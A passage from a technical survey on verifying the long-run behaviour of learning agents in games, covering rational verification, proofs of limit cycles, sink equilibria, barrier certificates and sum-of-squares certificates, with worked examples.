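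A usable requirement would specify a set of starting states, such as "at least 55% of companies are safe and users are evenly divided", and be checked from every state in that set. It would also have to specify whether agents experiment. In simulations with 100 users and 50 companies that occasionally tried a random strategy, populations consistently escaped the collapsed state and reached high levels of cooperation. In this market, a rule that banned all experimentation as a disturbance could make collapse permanent.

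### Checking behaviour by assuming equilibrium

Rational verification is a method for checking temporal requirements on groups of self-interested agents. The tester supplies a model of the system, each agent's goal and a claim about how the system will behave. The method checks whether the claim holds when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes a tool called EVE, which can check whether a claim holds in some or all of the runs that equilibrium strategies could produce. EVE can also determine whether the system has an equilibrium.

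An equilibrium in this setting covers each agent's plan for the whole future, so the agents' actions can keep changing. Rational verification can therefore handle some cycles, such as two players of Chicken taking turns to dare. But it assumes the agents have already found their equilibrium plans, and learning agents may never do so.

A requirement that holds in every Nash equilibrium can still fail in play, as the anti-coordination game shows. Suppose two agents each want their actions to differ infinitely often. This happens in every Nash equilibrium, because if the agents' plans would eventually lead them to match forever, either agent could work out the other's next move and choose the opposite. Rational verification would therefore approve the claim that their actions differ infinitely often. Yet under fictitious play the agents can match in every round, which makes the claim false.

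If no equilibrium exists, the statement "every rational response satisfies the claim" is automatically true, whatever the claim is. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, studies this problem for subgame-perfect equilibria, which rule out empty threats by requiring the players' plans to remain an equilibrium after any history. Some games with long-run average payoffs have no such equilibrium. Brice instead tests the claim against every response that is as rational as possible, using approximate equilibria in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating. This prevents claims from passing automatically, but it assumes that agents are nearly rational, and learners in the middle of a cycle may have a lot to gain by switching strategies.

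Ordinary verification assumes nothing about rationality and checks every run the system could produce, so it may reject a good system because of behaviour that no agent would choose. For learning agents, the template above takes a middle course by covering every run that their learning rules can produce from the named starts under the named disturbances. The tester must therefore know those learning rules, whereas rational verification needs only the agents' goals and available actions.

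## How can a limit cycle be proved to exist and to be stable?

To check a requirement such as "always back within $T$", a tester must know what the group does from every permitted start. Each simulation covers only one start, and a run that circles for a million steps may still be drifting slowly inwards or outwards. If a proof shows that every path approaches the same stable cycle, the tester only has to check that cycle and how paths approach it.

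### Cycles in the plane

The oldest tool is the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, which applies when two numbers describe the state. It assumes smooth equations, finitely many rest points, and a path that stays within a bounded region. In the long run, such a path approaches a rest point, a closed orbit, or a set of rest points joined by connecting paths, like the heteroclinic cycles described earlier. Chaos is impossible because paths in a plane can't cross. When a path returns close to an earlier position, the lap it has just made forms a barrier, so later laps must either keep moving inward or keep moving outward.

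To prove that a cycle exists, it is enough to find a ring-shaped region that paths can enter but not leave and that contains no rest point. Let $r$ be the distance from a centre and $\phi$ the angle, with

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r(1-r^2), \qquad \frac{d\phi}{dt} = 1.$$

At $r = 1/2$ the distance grows at a rate of 0.375, and at $r = 2$ it shrinks at a rate of 6. The state never stops turning, so the ring between these distances has no rest point and must contain a closed orbit, which here is the circle $r = 1$. Manchester and Slotine (2012), in *Transverse Contraction Criteria for Existence, Stability, and Robustness of a Limit Cycle*, note that such arguments show that at least one cycle exists, but not how many there are or whether they are stable.

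### Many players in a ring

It takes three numbers to describe the mixed strategies of three players with two actions each, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. Czechowski and Piliouras proved that its conclusion still holds for any number of players and any payoffs, as long as each player has two actions and at most one other player affects its payoff. The result covers the replicator dynamic and related rules in continuous time.

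The proof uses each player's score difference $z_i$, the running total for its first action minus the total for its second. In a ring, this difference changes at a rate that depends only on the previous player:

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = V_i(z_{i-1}).$$

Payoffs are linear in the neighbour's probabilities, so a rise in $z_{i-1}$ either always raises this rate or always lowers it. Mallet-Paret and Smith had already shown that rings with this property have the same three kinds of long-run behaviour as systems in the plane. Followers, the players attached to the ring from outside, don't make the behaviour more complicated. If a follower's neighbour repeats a cycle, the follower's score difference changes by the same amount on every lap. If that amount is zero, the follower cycles too; otherwise, it ends up always taking one action.

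Czechowski and Piliouras tried this on a four-player version of matching pennies, where two players want to match the player before them and two want to differ from that player. Some starting points led to closed orbits or to the mixed equilibrium, but almost all led to one of two equilibria in fixed actions. None led to chaos, although the state space has four dimensions.

The theorem doesn't determine which kind of long-run behaviour will occur. It also covers only paths on which the score differences stay bounded, so it leaves out play that approaches the edge, as in Jordan's game. Its conditions are hard to relax. Czechowski and Piliouras reproduced a chaotic attractor in a game with three players and two actions each, whose players do not affect one another in a simple ring. With three actions each, two players are enough for chaos, as in rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs for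 ties.

### The return map

Poincaré's return map reduces a cycle to a single point. The map is defined on a line that the cycle crosses, or on a surface if the state has more than two dimensions. For a point $x$ on it, $P(x)$ is the point where the path from $x$ next crosses in the same direction. The cycle crosses at a point where $P(x) = x$. Near that point, one lap multiplies small gaps by fixed factors called Floquet multipliers, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of $P$. If all the multipliers are smaller than 1 in absolute value, nearby paths get closer to the cycle with every lap. If any is larger than 1 in absolute value, some nearby paths move away.

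In the example above, $u = 1/r^2$ follows $du/dt = 2 - 2u$, so $u - 1$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2t}$. A lap takes $2\pi$ units of time, which gives

$$P(r) = \Big[1 + \Big(\frac{1}{r^2}-1\Big)e^{-4\pi}\Big]^{-1/2}.$$

The derivative at $r = 1$ is $e^{-4\pi}$, or about 0.0000035. If a disturbance moves the system 0.1 away from the circle, the distance shrinks to less than a millionth of a unit after one lap.

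The multiplier depends on the length of the lap as well as the speed of recovery. If the state turned ten times as fast, the multiplier would be $e^{-0.4\pi} \approx 0.28$, although gaps would close just as quickly. The Floquet exponent, which is the logarithm of the multiplier divided by the time per lap, is the useful number for a deadline in units of time. It is −2 at either speed, so a small gap shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 1.15 units.

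The multiplier can be misleading for large disturbances. The table compares the time it predicts with the exact time the system takes to come within 1% of the circle.

| Distance from centre after the disturbance | Predicted time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

If a disturbance puts the system exactly at the centre, it never recovers.

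A push along the cycle doesn't fade, so a state moved forward by 10 degrees stays 10 degrees ahead. This doesn't affect whether a value stays above a minimum or below a maximum, but it matters if agents have to keep to a shared timetable.

Trajectories return to some other stable cycles far more slowly. In the altered bilinear game of Hsieh and colleagues, where GAN training methods approach a cycle of radius 1.15, the multiplier is about $e^{-2\pi\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a small distance from the cycle shrinks by only 6% per lap and takes about 37 laps to fall to a tenth of its initial size.

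*Contraction theory* (2026) describes the same kind of stability in terms of area. Near a stable cycle, gaps between nearby trajectories persist along the flow but shrink across it, so every small patch of surface loses area. The paper proves that area shrinks exponentially, in a suitable measure, exactly when the classical Andronov-Witt condition holds, meaning that every multiplier except the one along the flow is smaller than 1.

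Few systems have a formula for $P$, so researchers usually find cycles numerically and must then show that rounding errors haven't misled them. In *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics*, Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy (2025) explain how to do this for systems that move in steps. They write the cycle as the solution of an equation, compute an approximate solution, and prove that a correction procedure brings all the points in a small ball around it closer together. The ball must then contain exactly one true cycle. They found more than 8,000 cycles in a one-variable population model and more than 800,000 in a predator-prey model. Most were unstable, so a real system would be unlikely to follow them.

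### Proving a cycle without locating it

To use a return map, a tester needs at least a rough idea of where the cycle is. In a group of learners, a small error in the payoffs can move the cycle, and the tester would then have to start again. Manchester and Slotine's method, transverse contraction, doesn't require knowing where the cycle is.

Let $dx/dt = f(x)$ be the system and $A(x)$ the matrix of derivatives of $f$. A small gap $\delta$ between two paths changes at the rate $A\delta$. A metric, a positive-definite matrix $M(x)$ at each state, measures the length of the gap as $\sqrt{\delta^\top M \delta}$. Ordinary contraction requires every gap to shrink, which brings all paths to the same rest point. No cycle can meet this requirement, because two states on the same cycle follow each other forever without meeting. Transverse contraction only requires gaps at right angles to the flow to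 shrink:

$$\delta^\top\big(A^\top M + MA + \dot M + 2\lambda M\big)\,\delta \le 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \delta^\top M f = 0,$$

where $\lambda > 0$ is the rate of shrinking and $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along the path. Suppose this holds throughout a bounded, connected region that paths can't leave. If the region contains no rest point, Manchester and Slotine proved that it contains exactly one cycle, which every path in the region approaches.

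The proof joins two states by a curve inside the region and lets one state move faster or slower along its own path. This change of speed removes the part of the gap that lies along the flow, and the inequality ensures that the rest shrinks. All paths therefore approach the same set of states. The proof then places a surface across the flow at a point in that set. The return map on this surface brings any two points closer together, so it has exactly one fixed point, and the path through that point is the cycle.

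For the system $dr/dt = r(1-r^2)$, ordinary distance works as the metric. The length of a small gap at right angles to the flow changes at the relative rate

$$(1-r^2) - \frac{2r^2}{1+(1-r^2)^2}.$$

The rate is −2 on the circle and −0.27 or lower everywhere in the ring from $r = 0.7$ to $r = 2$. Paths enter the ring at both edges, so the ring contains exactly one cycle, which is stable. The guaranteed rate of 0.27 is much slower than the true rate near the circle because it has to hold everywhere in the ring.

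Now suppose the equation is $dr/dt = r(a - r^2)$ and we know only that $a$ is between 0.5 and 1.1. The cycle could have any radius from 0.71 to 1.05. The rate is still negative throughout the ring for each of these values of $a$ when $a - r^2$ replaces $1 - r^2$, so each gives one stable cycle.

The method also bounds the effect of continuing disturbances. If outside forces raise or lower the rate of change of $r$ by up to 0.1, paths that start in the ring end up with $r$ between 0.946 and 1.047 and stay there. In general, Manchester and Slotine show that disturbances of size at most $d$ leave the system within about $d/\lambda$ of its original cycle, measured in the metric, which is ultimate boundedness around a cycle instead of a reference point.

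They also studied connected systems. If a system that settles feeds into one that cycles, the combined system still has a unique stable cycle. If the cycling system feeds into the settling one, both end up oscillating. When each affects the other, a cycle is guaranteed only under further conditions, for example if the two effects are equal and opposite in suitable coordinates.

A stable cycle may exist even if a search for a metric fails. If all paths in a region approach one stable cycle, a suitable metric exists, but it may be complicated. *On a matrix-valued PDE characterizing a contraction metric for a periodic orbit* (Giesl, 2018) describes such a metric as the solution of a partial differential equation.

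### Finding the metric by computer

Manchester and Slotine rewrote their condition in terms of $W = M^{-1}$:

$$WA^\top + AW - \dot W + 2\lambda W - \rho f f^\top \preceq 0, \qquad \rho(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The unknowns $W$ and $\rho$ now appear only linearly, so a computer can search for them by convex optimisation, which can't get stuck at a merely local best solution.

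The inequality has to hold at infinitely many states. If $f$, $W$ and $\rho$ are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming can check the inequality at all of them at once. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative, so the program looks for a $W$ and $\rho$ that make the required expressions sums of squares. Manchester and Slotine used this method on a two-variable model of a jet engine, whose rest point becomes unstable when one parameter falls slightly below −1. They proved that the model then has a stable oscillation, using polynomials of degree four for $W$ on a disc of radius 10. They had to exclude a small area around the unstable rest point for the theorem to apply. *Algebraic Test for Asymptotic Stability of Periodic Orbits for Polynomial Systems* (2021) develops a related test. The replicator dynamic is also polynomial, so these methods can in principle be used on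 it. They don't directly apply to multiplicative weights, which has exponentials and moves in discrete steps.

Other methods don't require polynomials. *Proving the Convergence to Limit Cycles using Periodically Decreasing Jacobian Matrix Measures* (2023) starts from a step-by-step numerical approximation and proves that a cycle exists, with an invariant set around it and a region from which paths approach it. A designer who controls the system can also build in a cycle. *Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025) does this for motion policies. One version approaches its cycle exponentially from every starting point except the exact centre.

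Several groups have trained neural networks to propose metrics. A low error on sampled states doesn't prove that the inequality holds between them, so it needs a separate check. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) uses a test function that must not be positive and evaluates it on a grid. If the function can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and no state is further than $\tau$ from a grid point, then a value of $-L\tau$ or less at every grid point proves the inequality everywhere.

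The number of grid points needed rises steeply with the number of variables. For $n$ variables between −1 and 1, a grid is fine enough if it has $1 + L\sqrt{n}/s$ points along each axis, where $s$ is the amount by which the true function stays below zero. With $L = 10$ and $s = 0.5$, two variables need 900 points and ten variables need more than $10^{18}$.

Preciado also calculates how much model error a certificate can tolerate. This requires a limit on the error in both $f$ and its derivatives, which a close fit to data doesn't provide. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller and its metric together, also with a formal guarantee. Both papers deal with ordinary contraction, so their methods would need adapting before they could certify a cycle.

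### Preference graphs

In a game, the payoffs can show where a cycle will be. They define a preference graph, which has a node for every combination of fixed actions. An arrow runs from one node to another if they differ only in one player's action and that player earns at least as much at the second. The arrow's weight is that player's gain.

A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out. An equilibrium in which every player would lose by switching forms a sink equilibrium on its own. In matching pennies, all four combinations of actions form one sink equilibrium. *What preferences can* (2026) shows that a random walk along the arrows must end in a sink equilibrium. *Preference graphs* (2025), a survey, concludes that sink equilibria seem to predict the long-run behaviour of the replicator dynamic better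 than Nash equilibria do.

### An eigenvalue test for cycles in games

Biggar and Papadimitriou found an efficient way to test whether a given sequence of action combinations is a stable cycle. Under the best-response dynamic, each player has a running score for every action. Let $w$ be the list of all these scores. While the players stay at a combination $p$, the scores grow at constant rates $u(p)$. If the next change is one player's switch from action 1 to action 2, it happens when those two scores become equal, after a time

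$$\tau = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{u_2(p) - u_1(p)}.$$

The scores are then $w + \tau u(p)$. Since $\tau$ is linear in $w$, this step multiplies $w$ by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices for all the steps gives one matrix for the whole lap, which is an exact return map.

The sequence is a stable cycle if this matrix has a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and if play starting from the corresponding eigenvector follows the sequence, spending some time at each combination. Here an eigenvalue above 1 means only that the scores grow, although it usually indicates instability. The players' choices depend on the proportions between scores, and each lap shrinks errors in these proportions by the ratio of the other eigenvalues to $\lambda$, which serves as a Floquet multiplier.

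Four-step cycles, such as the one in matching pennies, fail the test because their scores don't grow from one lap to the next. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that play can keep following such a cycle only if the actions in it are exactly those used in some Nash equilibrium.

They also proved that a cycle is stable under the best-response dynamic exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. When the differences between scores are large, a replicator player puts nearly all its probability on its best action, so the two dynamics follow almost the same cycle. A tester can therefore use the matrix for both dynamics. The theorem doesn't cover multiplicative weights with a fixed step size.

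The test takes time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the sequence, but someone has to propose the sequence first. It is an open question whether a computer can find stable cycles efficiently.

### Cycles with no way out

Sometimes the graph is enough to prove stability without calculating eigenvalues. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that if a cycle is a sink equilibrium, it is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) had shown this only for cycles in which every step brings the same gain. For a four-step cycle, the attractor is the whole square of the two players' mixed strategies, not just its edges.

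In this theorem, best-response play can only move along arrows, so it can't leave a cycle that has no outgoing arrows. If the cycle has more than four steps, the time spent at each combination also grows from lap to lap, which gives the matrix an eigenvalue above 1. Small changes to the payoffs don't matter unless they reverse an arrow.

The payoff table given earlier for Shapley's game doesn't quite meet the condition. Three combinations, (A,C), (B,A) and (C,B), lie off the six-step circuit and give both players zero. Player 2 also gets zero at (A,A), so it could switch to C without lowering its payoff, and an arrow therefore leads out of the circuit. If we lower both players' payoffs at those three combinations to −0.1, every arrow between them and the circuit points into the circuit. The graph then has 18 arrows, six that form the circuit and 12 that lead into it. The circuit is a sink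 equilibrium and therefore an attractor.

The run lengths show how strongly it attracts. With the lower payoffs, each run depends on the three before it:

$$n_k = 1.1\,n_{k-1} + 0.1\,n_{k-2} + n_{k-3}.$$

Each run is about 1.57 times as long as the one before, so the main eigenvalue for a six-run lap is about 15. Over each lap, deviations from this steady growth shrink to 26% of their size, or to 1.7% relative to the growing scores. The cycle in the original table also passes the eigenvalue test, with a main eigenvalue of 9.9 and deviations that shrink to about 3% per lap, although it isn't a sink equilibrium.

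Under fictitious play, recovery takes longer the later a disturbance comes. For a deviation to shrink to a tenth of its size, the whole history has to grow to about 4.6 times its length at the time of the disturbance. That takes roughly 360 more rounds if the disturbance comes after 100 rounds, and 3.6 million more if it comes after a million. The cycle is stable, but it can't meet a requirement to recover within a fixed time.

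In Jordan's game, the two outcomes outside the six-step cycle have only outgoing arrows, so the cycle is also a sink equilibrium. This holds for every positive $M$ in the version Kleinberg and colleagues studied, although their own proof needed $M$ to be at least 7. Their result was stronger in that it covered almost every starting point, whereas the newer theorem covers only those near the cycle.

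### Motion more complex than a cycle

Many games have no stable cycle to test. For these games, mathematicians use a broader idea of repetition called chain recurrence. Milionis and colleagues explain it by imagining an adversary who manipulates a computer's rounding errors to make a path look like a cycle. A state is chain recurrent if the adversary can always bring the system back to it, however small the permitted errors. More precisely, for every $\epsilon > 0$ and every time $\tau$, there must be a route back that alternates between following the system for at least $\tau$ and jumping by at most $\epsilon$.

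In the system $dr/dt = r(1-r^2)$, only the centre and the circle $r = 1$ are chain recurrent. From $r = 0.5$ the system moves outwards, and tiny jumps can't bring it back. In matching pennies under the replicator dynamic, every state is chain recurrent, because tiny jumps can move the system from one closed orbit to the next.

Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every system of this kind on a bounded, closed space divides into chain-recurrent parts and one-way motion between them. There is always a continuous function $V$ that falls along every path outside the chain-recurrent set and is constant on each connected part of it. In the example we can use $V = (1-r^2)^2$, which changes at the rate

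$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -4r^2(1-r^2)^2.$$

This is negative except at the centre, where $V = 1$, and on the circle, where $V = 0$. Conley's theorem guarantees that such a function exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one.

Milionis and colleagues use this idea to define convergence in their impossibility theorem. Under their definition, all play converges to the Nash equilibria only if those equilibria make up the whole chain-recurrent set. In 2019 Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed treating the players' long-run behaviour as the outcome of a game, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Chain-recurrent sets describe that behaviour, but in general there can be infinitely many of them and they can be extremely complicated.

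### Computing where play ends up

Sink equilibria are a more practical approximation. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) treats a game as a map from a distribution of starting states to the probabilities of ending in each sink equilibrium. It cites a 2023 proof by Biggar and Shames that each chain-recurrent component where replicator play ends up contains at least one sink equilibrium.

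A computer can find all the sink equilibria in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. This is fast for small games, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. Hakim and colleagues note that the problem is PSPACE-complete for games described more compactly, by a network of who affects whom, so an efficient general method is very unlikely.

They find the probabilities for starts in fixed actions using a random walk on the graph, in which the chance of following an arrow is proportional to its gain. In Chicken, if both players dare, each gains 1 by yielding, so the walk reaches each of the two fixed-action equilibria half the time. If player 1 gained 3 instead, player 1 would yield 75% of the time. The walk crosses ties with vanishingly small probability, and some groups of outcomes have no other exit. The algorithm merges each such group into one node,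 works out where its ties lead, and repeats until it can solve ordinary linear equations. In one of their games, an equilibrium in fixed actions lies outside every sink equilibrium because a tie leads away from it.

When play starts from mixed strategies, they sampled starting states and simulated a noisy version of the replicator dynamic. They ran this on a laptop for random games with 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 actions, and stopped once the running estimate was within 1% of the final one. These results are estimates, so they don't rule out a rare starting state that leads somewhere else.

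A tester can learn more from finding a forbidden combination of actions in a sink equilibrium than from finding none. If a sink equilibrium contains a forbidden combination, so does the chain-recurrent component around it, and arbitrarily small disturbances could eventually lead play to that combination. But the component may be larger than the sink equilibrium, so a sink equilibrium with only acceptable combinations doesn't prove that play will be acceptable. Hakim and colleagues leave open when the component and the sink equilibrium coincide. Even if they do, the result could be uninformative, as in matching pennies, where the sink equilibrium contains every combination of actions in the game.

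## How can limits be proved without finding the cycle?

A supervisor who requires prices to stay between two limits only needs proof that no price path from a permitted start crosses either limit. The same proof can work whether prices settle, cycle or move chaotically, so nobody has to find a cycle first.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function $B(x)$ of the state that separates the permitted starts $X_0$ from the forbidden states. For a system $dx/dt = f(x)$, Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, use three conditions:

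- $B \le 0$ at every permitted start
- $B > 0$ at every forbidden state
- $\nabla B\cdot f - \lambda B < 0$ at every state, for some polynomial $\lambda$

Here $\nabla B\cdot f$ is the rate at which $B$ changes along a path. A path that starts with $B \le 0$ can reach a forbidden state only by crossing the surface $B = 0$. On that surface the term $\lambda B$ is zero, so $B$ must be falling, and the path can't cross. The states with $B \le 0$ therefore form an invariant set.

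Take rock-paper-scissors in a single population, where a win earns 2 and a loss costs 1, and require every share to stay between 15% and 55%. If any share is outside those limits, the product $xyz$ is below 0.0279. We can therefore use

$$B = 0.028 - xyz, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\frac{xyz}{2}\big[(x-y)^2+(y-z)^2+(z-x)^2\big].$$

With $\lambda = B$, the third condition becomes $dB/dt - B^2 < 0$. Neither $dB/dt$ nor $-B^2$ is ever positive, and $dB/dt$ is zero only at equal shares and on the edge. $B$ is not zero in both cases, so the condition always holds. Every population that starts with a product of at least 0.028 therefore stays within the limits forever. We didn't have to solve the equations or know that the population spirals inwards.

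The certificate also tolerates errors in the model. On the surface $B = 0$, the product grows by at least 6.9% per unit of time, so the limits still hold even if each type's payoff is wrong by up to 0.065 at every moment. In the zero-sum game, $B$ is constant, so the certificate allows no error.

A rule that moves in steps could jump over the surface, so its certificate must instead meet the condition that if $B \le 0$ now, then $B \le 0$ after the next step. Multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.25 meets this condition here. From shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, one step raises their product by 0.8%, about half as much as the replicator dynamic does in the same time.

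A barrier keeps a path inside its limits but doesn't bound how long recovery takes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that does. If a positive function $V$ falls at a rate of at least $\kappa V$ whenever it is between $c_1$ and $c_2$, then $V$ falls from $c_2$ to $c_1$ within $\ln(c_2/c_1)/\kappa$ units of time. In the same game, with $V = 1/(xyz)$, $V$ falls at a rate of at least $0.0168V$ while the product $xyz$ is between 0.028 and 0.035. Every path from a permitted start therefore reaches a product of 0.035 within 14 units of time, and from then on every share stays between 24% and 43%.

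### Bounding an average

Tobasco, Goluskin and Doering (2017), in *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems*, bound long-run averages in a similar way. Suppose a path stays in a bounded region, and $V$ is any smooth function on that region. $V$ can't keep rising or falling forever, so its rate of change averages zero. Adding that rate to a quantity $\Phi$ leaves the long-run average of $\Phi$ unchanged:

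$$\overline{\Phi} = \overline{\Phi + \nabla V\cdot f} \;\le\; \max_x\,\big[\Phi(x) + \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side involves states but no paths. Mathematicians call $V$ an auxiliary function. The earlier proof that average payoffs become equal under the replicator dynamic uses the logarithm of a share as $V$.

Suppose the cost of crowding in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors is $x^2$, where $x$ is the share playing rock. The population starts with half its members on rock and a quarter on each of the others. If we choose

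$$V = \tfrac13\Big[\ln\frac{z}{y} + y - z\Big], \qquad\text{then}\qquad x^2 + \frac{dV}{dt} = \frac13 - \frac23\,(xy+yz+zx).$$

On this loop the product of the shares stays at 1/32, which keeps $xy+yz+zx$ between 0.3125 and 0.3182. The average cost is therefore between 0.121 and 0.125, or 9% to 12.5% higher than at the equilibrium.

A better $V$ would narrow the range. Tobasco and colleagues proved that the best upper bound from auxiliary functions equals the largest average that any path in the region attains. Their proof replaces each path with a distribution giving the share of time the path spends in each part of the region. For a distribution that comes from a real path, the rate of change of every $V$ averages zero. For any other distribution, some $V$ has a nonzero average rate, and multiplying that $V$ by a large number makes the penalty as large as we like. So if $V$ is chosen after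 the distribution, the penalty rules out every distribution the system cannot maintain. Because the distributions form a convex, compact set, the order can be swapped so that $V$ is chosen first, as a bound requires.

They tested the method on the Lorenz system, a famous set of three equations with chaotic solutions, by bounding the average of $z^4$:

| Degree of the polynomial $V$ | Upper bound on the average of $z^4$ |
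|---|---|
| 4 | 635,908 |
| 6 | 595,152 |
| 8 | 592,935 |
| 10 | 592,827.568 |
| 12 | 592,827.344 |

The shortest periodic orbit has an average of about 592,827.338, so the last bound is nearly exact. The bound also covers every chaotic path, as well as unstable orbits that a real system would almost never follow. These unstable orbits can push the bound well above the average observed in practice. Tobasco and colleagues note that finding the extremes among stable paths alone can be prohibitively difficult.

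### Bounding a peak

To bound the highest value a quantity $\Phi$ ever reaches, Fantuzzi and Goluskin (2020), in *Bounding extreme events in nonlinear dynamics using convex optimization*, require two inequalities at every relevant state and time:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla V\cdot f \le 0, \qquad \Phi \le V.$$

The first condition means that $V$ never rises along a path, so $\Phi$ can never exceed the value $V$ had at the start. In one example, a quantity peaks at about 0.3006 before decaying. A quadratic $V$ gives a bound of 1 on that peak, while a polynomial of degree eight gives a bound that matches it to nine significant figures.

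For sufficiently regular equations, these bounds can come arbitrarily close to the true peak if the time is finite and the states lie in a closed, bounded region. Over infinite time they may not, and lasting cycles are particularly difficult. A function that never rises must be constant on a closed orbit, because it has to return to its starting value. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the polynomial $xyz$ is constant on each loop, but most limit cycles have no such polynomial. A barrier certificate avoids this problem because $B$ has to fall only on the surface $B = 0$, which can lie away from the cycle.

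Limits can also be proved for a fixed period in systems that eventually break them. Under multiplicative weights in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the population spirals outwards, so no certificate can guarantee that every share stays at or above 15% forever. But no share can be below 15% while the product of the three shares is above 0.0271, and each step of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the logarithm of that product by at most about $0.0965\,\varepsilon^2$. If the shares start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the 15% floor therefore holds for at least $1.05/\varepsilon^2$ steps, which is 16 steps at a step size of 0.25 and 10,500 at 0.01.

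### Finding the function by computer

All these inequalities have the form "this expression is never negative". If the expression is a polynomial, deciding this exactly is NP-hard. Sum-of-squares optimisation, which Manchester and Slotine used to find their metrics, looks instead for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares.

Such a sum exists exactly when the polynomial equals $m^\top W m$, where $m$ is a list of simple terms such as $x$ and $xy$, and $W$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue. In the rock-paper-scissors game above, the growth rate of $xyz$ is

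$$x^2+y^2+z^2-xy-yz-zx = \begin{pmatrix}x&y&z\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\z\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 3/2 and 3/2, which proves that the product never falls. If the polynomial has unknown coefficients, a computer can search for them and $W$ together using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.

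Barrier certificates are harder to find because the unknowns $B$ and $\lambda$ multiply each other, so the problem is no longer convex. Ren and Zhao trained a language model to propose $B$. To make each training example, they chose a $B$ first and then constructed a system for which it works. Once $B$ is fixed, the remaining check is convex. They report that the whole process is several orders of magnitude faster than older numerical methods. A bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the check would reject it.

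Some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares, so a search can fail even if the inequality is true. The matrix $W$ also grows quickly with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree six, it has 10 rows with two variables, 286 with ten and 1,771 with twenty. Five players with five actions each need twenty variables. However, Fantuzzi and Goluskin computed very sharp bounds for one system with 16 variables.

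### Certificates for games

A certificate requires the learning rule, which an outside supervisor may not know. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras, 2023) shows how to recover it from about five observations of a single run. The method fits polynomials to the players' strategies and rates of change, and uses sum-of-squares constraints to rule out impossible answers. For example, the probabilities must keep adding up to one, and players can be required to move towards actions with higher payoffs. The method recovered the replicator dynamic almost perfectly in matching pennies and in a chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors. It assumes that the payoffs are known. A certificate built on the fitted rule would need a margin, like the 0.065 above, large enough to cover the error in the fit.

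Höhener and Bichler (2026), in *Stability Beyond Minty*, applied sum-of-squares methods to price competition between firms with private costs. They searched for Lyapunov functions, which fall along every path until it reaches the equilibrium. They tried 243 combinations of market, learning rule and pricing strategy, with each strategy a line of two to four straight segments. The solver returned a candidate every time, including in 111 cases that provably violate the Minty condition, a standard assumption in convergence proofs. The candidate fell at a positive rate in 237 cases, but the rate rounded to zero in the other six, which need separate assessment. Because the solver works with rounded numbers, they accept a candidate as a numerical certificate only after further checks.

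All the firms in this study share one set of parameters, because the learning rule is a method for computing the equilibrium. The results therefore don't show that rival firms would converge if each used its own algorithm.

*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) treats the players separately. One example adds a fourth action, "coordinate", to rock-paper-scissors. Each player earns 2 if both choose it and nothing if only one does. At the start, player 1 coordinates 10% of the time and player 2 96%. Player 2's share falls at first because player 1 so rarely coordinates. The certificate still proves that both end up always coordinating, because player 2's high share leads player 1 to coordinate more before player 2's share falls too far. In random games, the region the certificate covers shrinks rapidly as the number of actions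 grows. But every path that converges to the target eventually enters that region, so a supervisor can repeat the test while the players learn.

These are proofs of convergence, which a group that cycles forever can't satisfy. Proofs of bounded cycling also exist, but mathematicians have mostly found them by hand, using conserved quantities:

- *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) describes the standard case, in which the weighted product of the shares stays constant if an equilibrium uses every action.
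- *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* proves recurrence for networks of many players whose games become zero-sum after rescaling.
- *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) shows that a conserved quantity with bounded level sets keeps every path bounded. With two dimensions the path is periodic, and with more it may be chaotic.
- *Constants of Motion* (2021) finds conserved quantities for some rules that move in steps.

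The permanence test for rock-paper-scissors populations is another proof of this kind, and it doesn't need a conserved quantity. There seem to be no sum-of-squares proofs of bounded cycling in games yet, but Manchester and Slotine used the method to prove that a jet-engine model oscillates. So barrier certificates like the one above should be feasible for small games with polynomial learning rules.

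### Verifiers for neural networks

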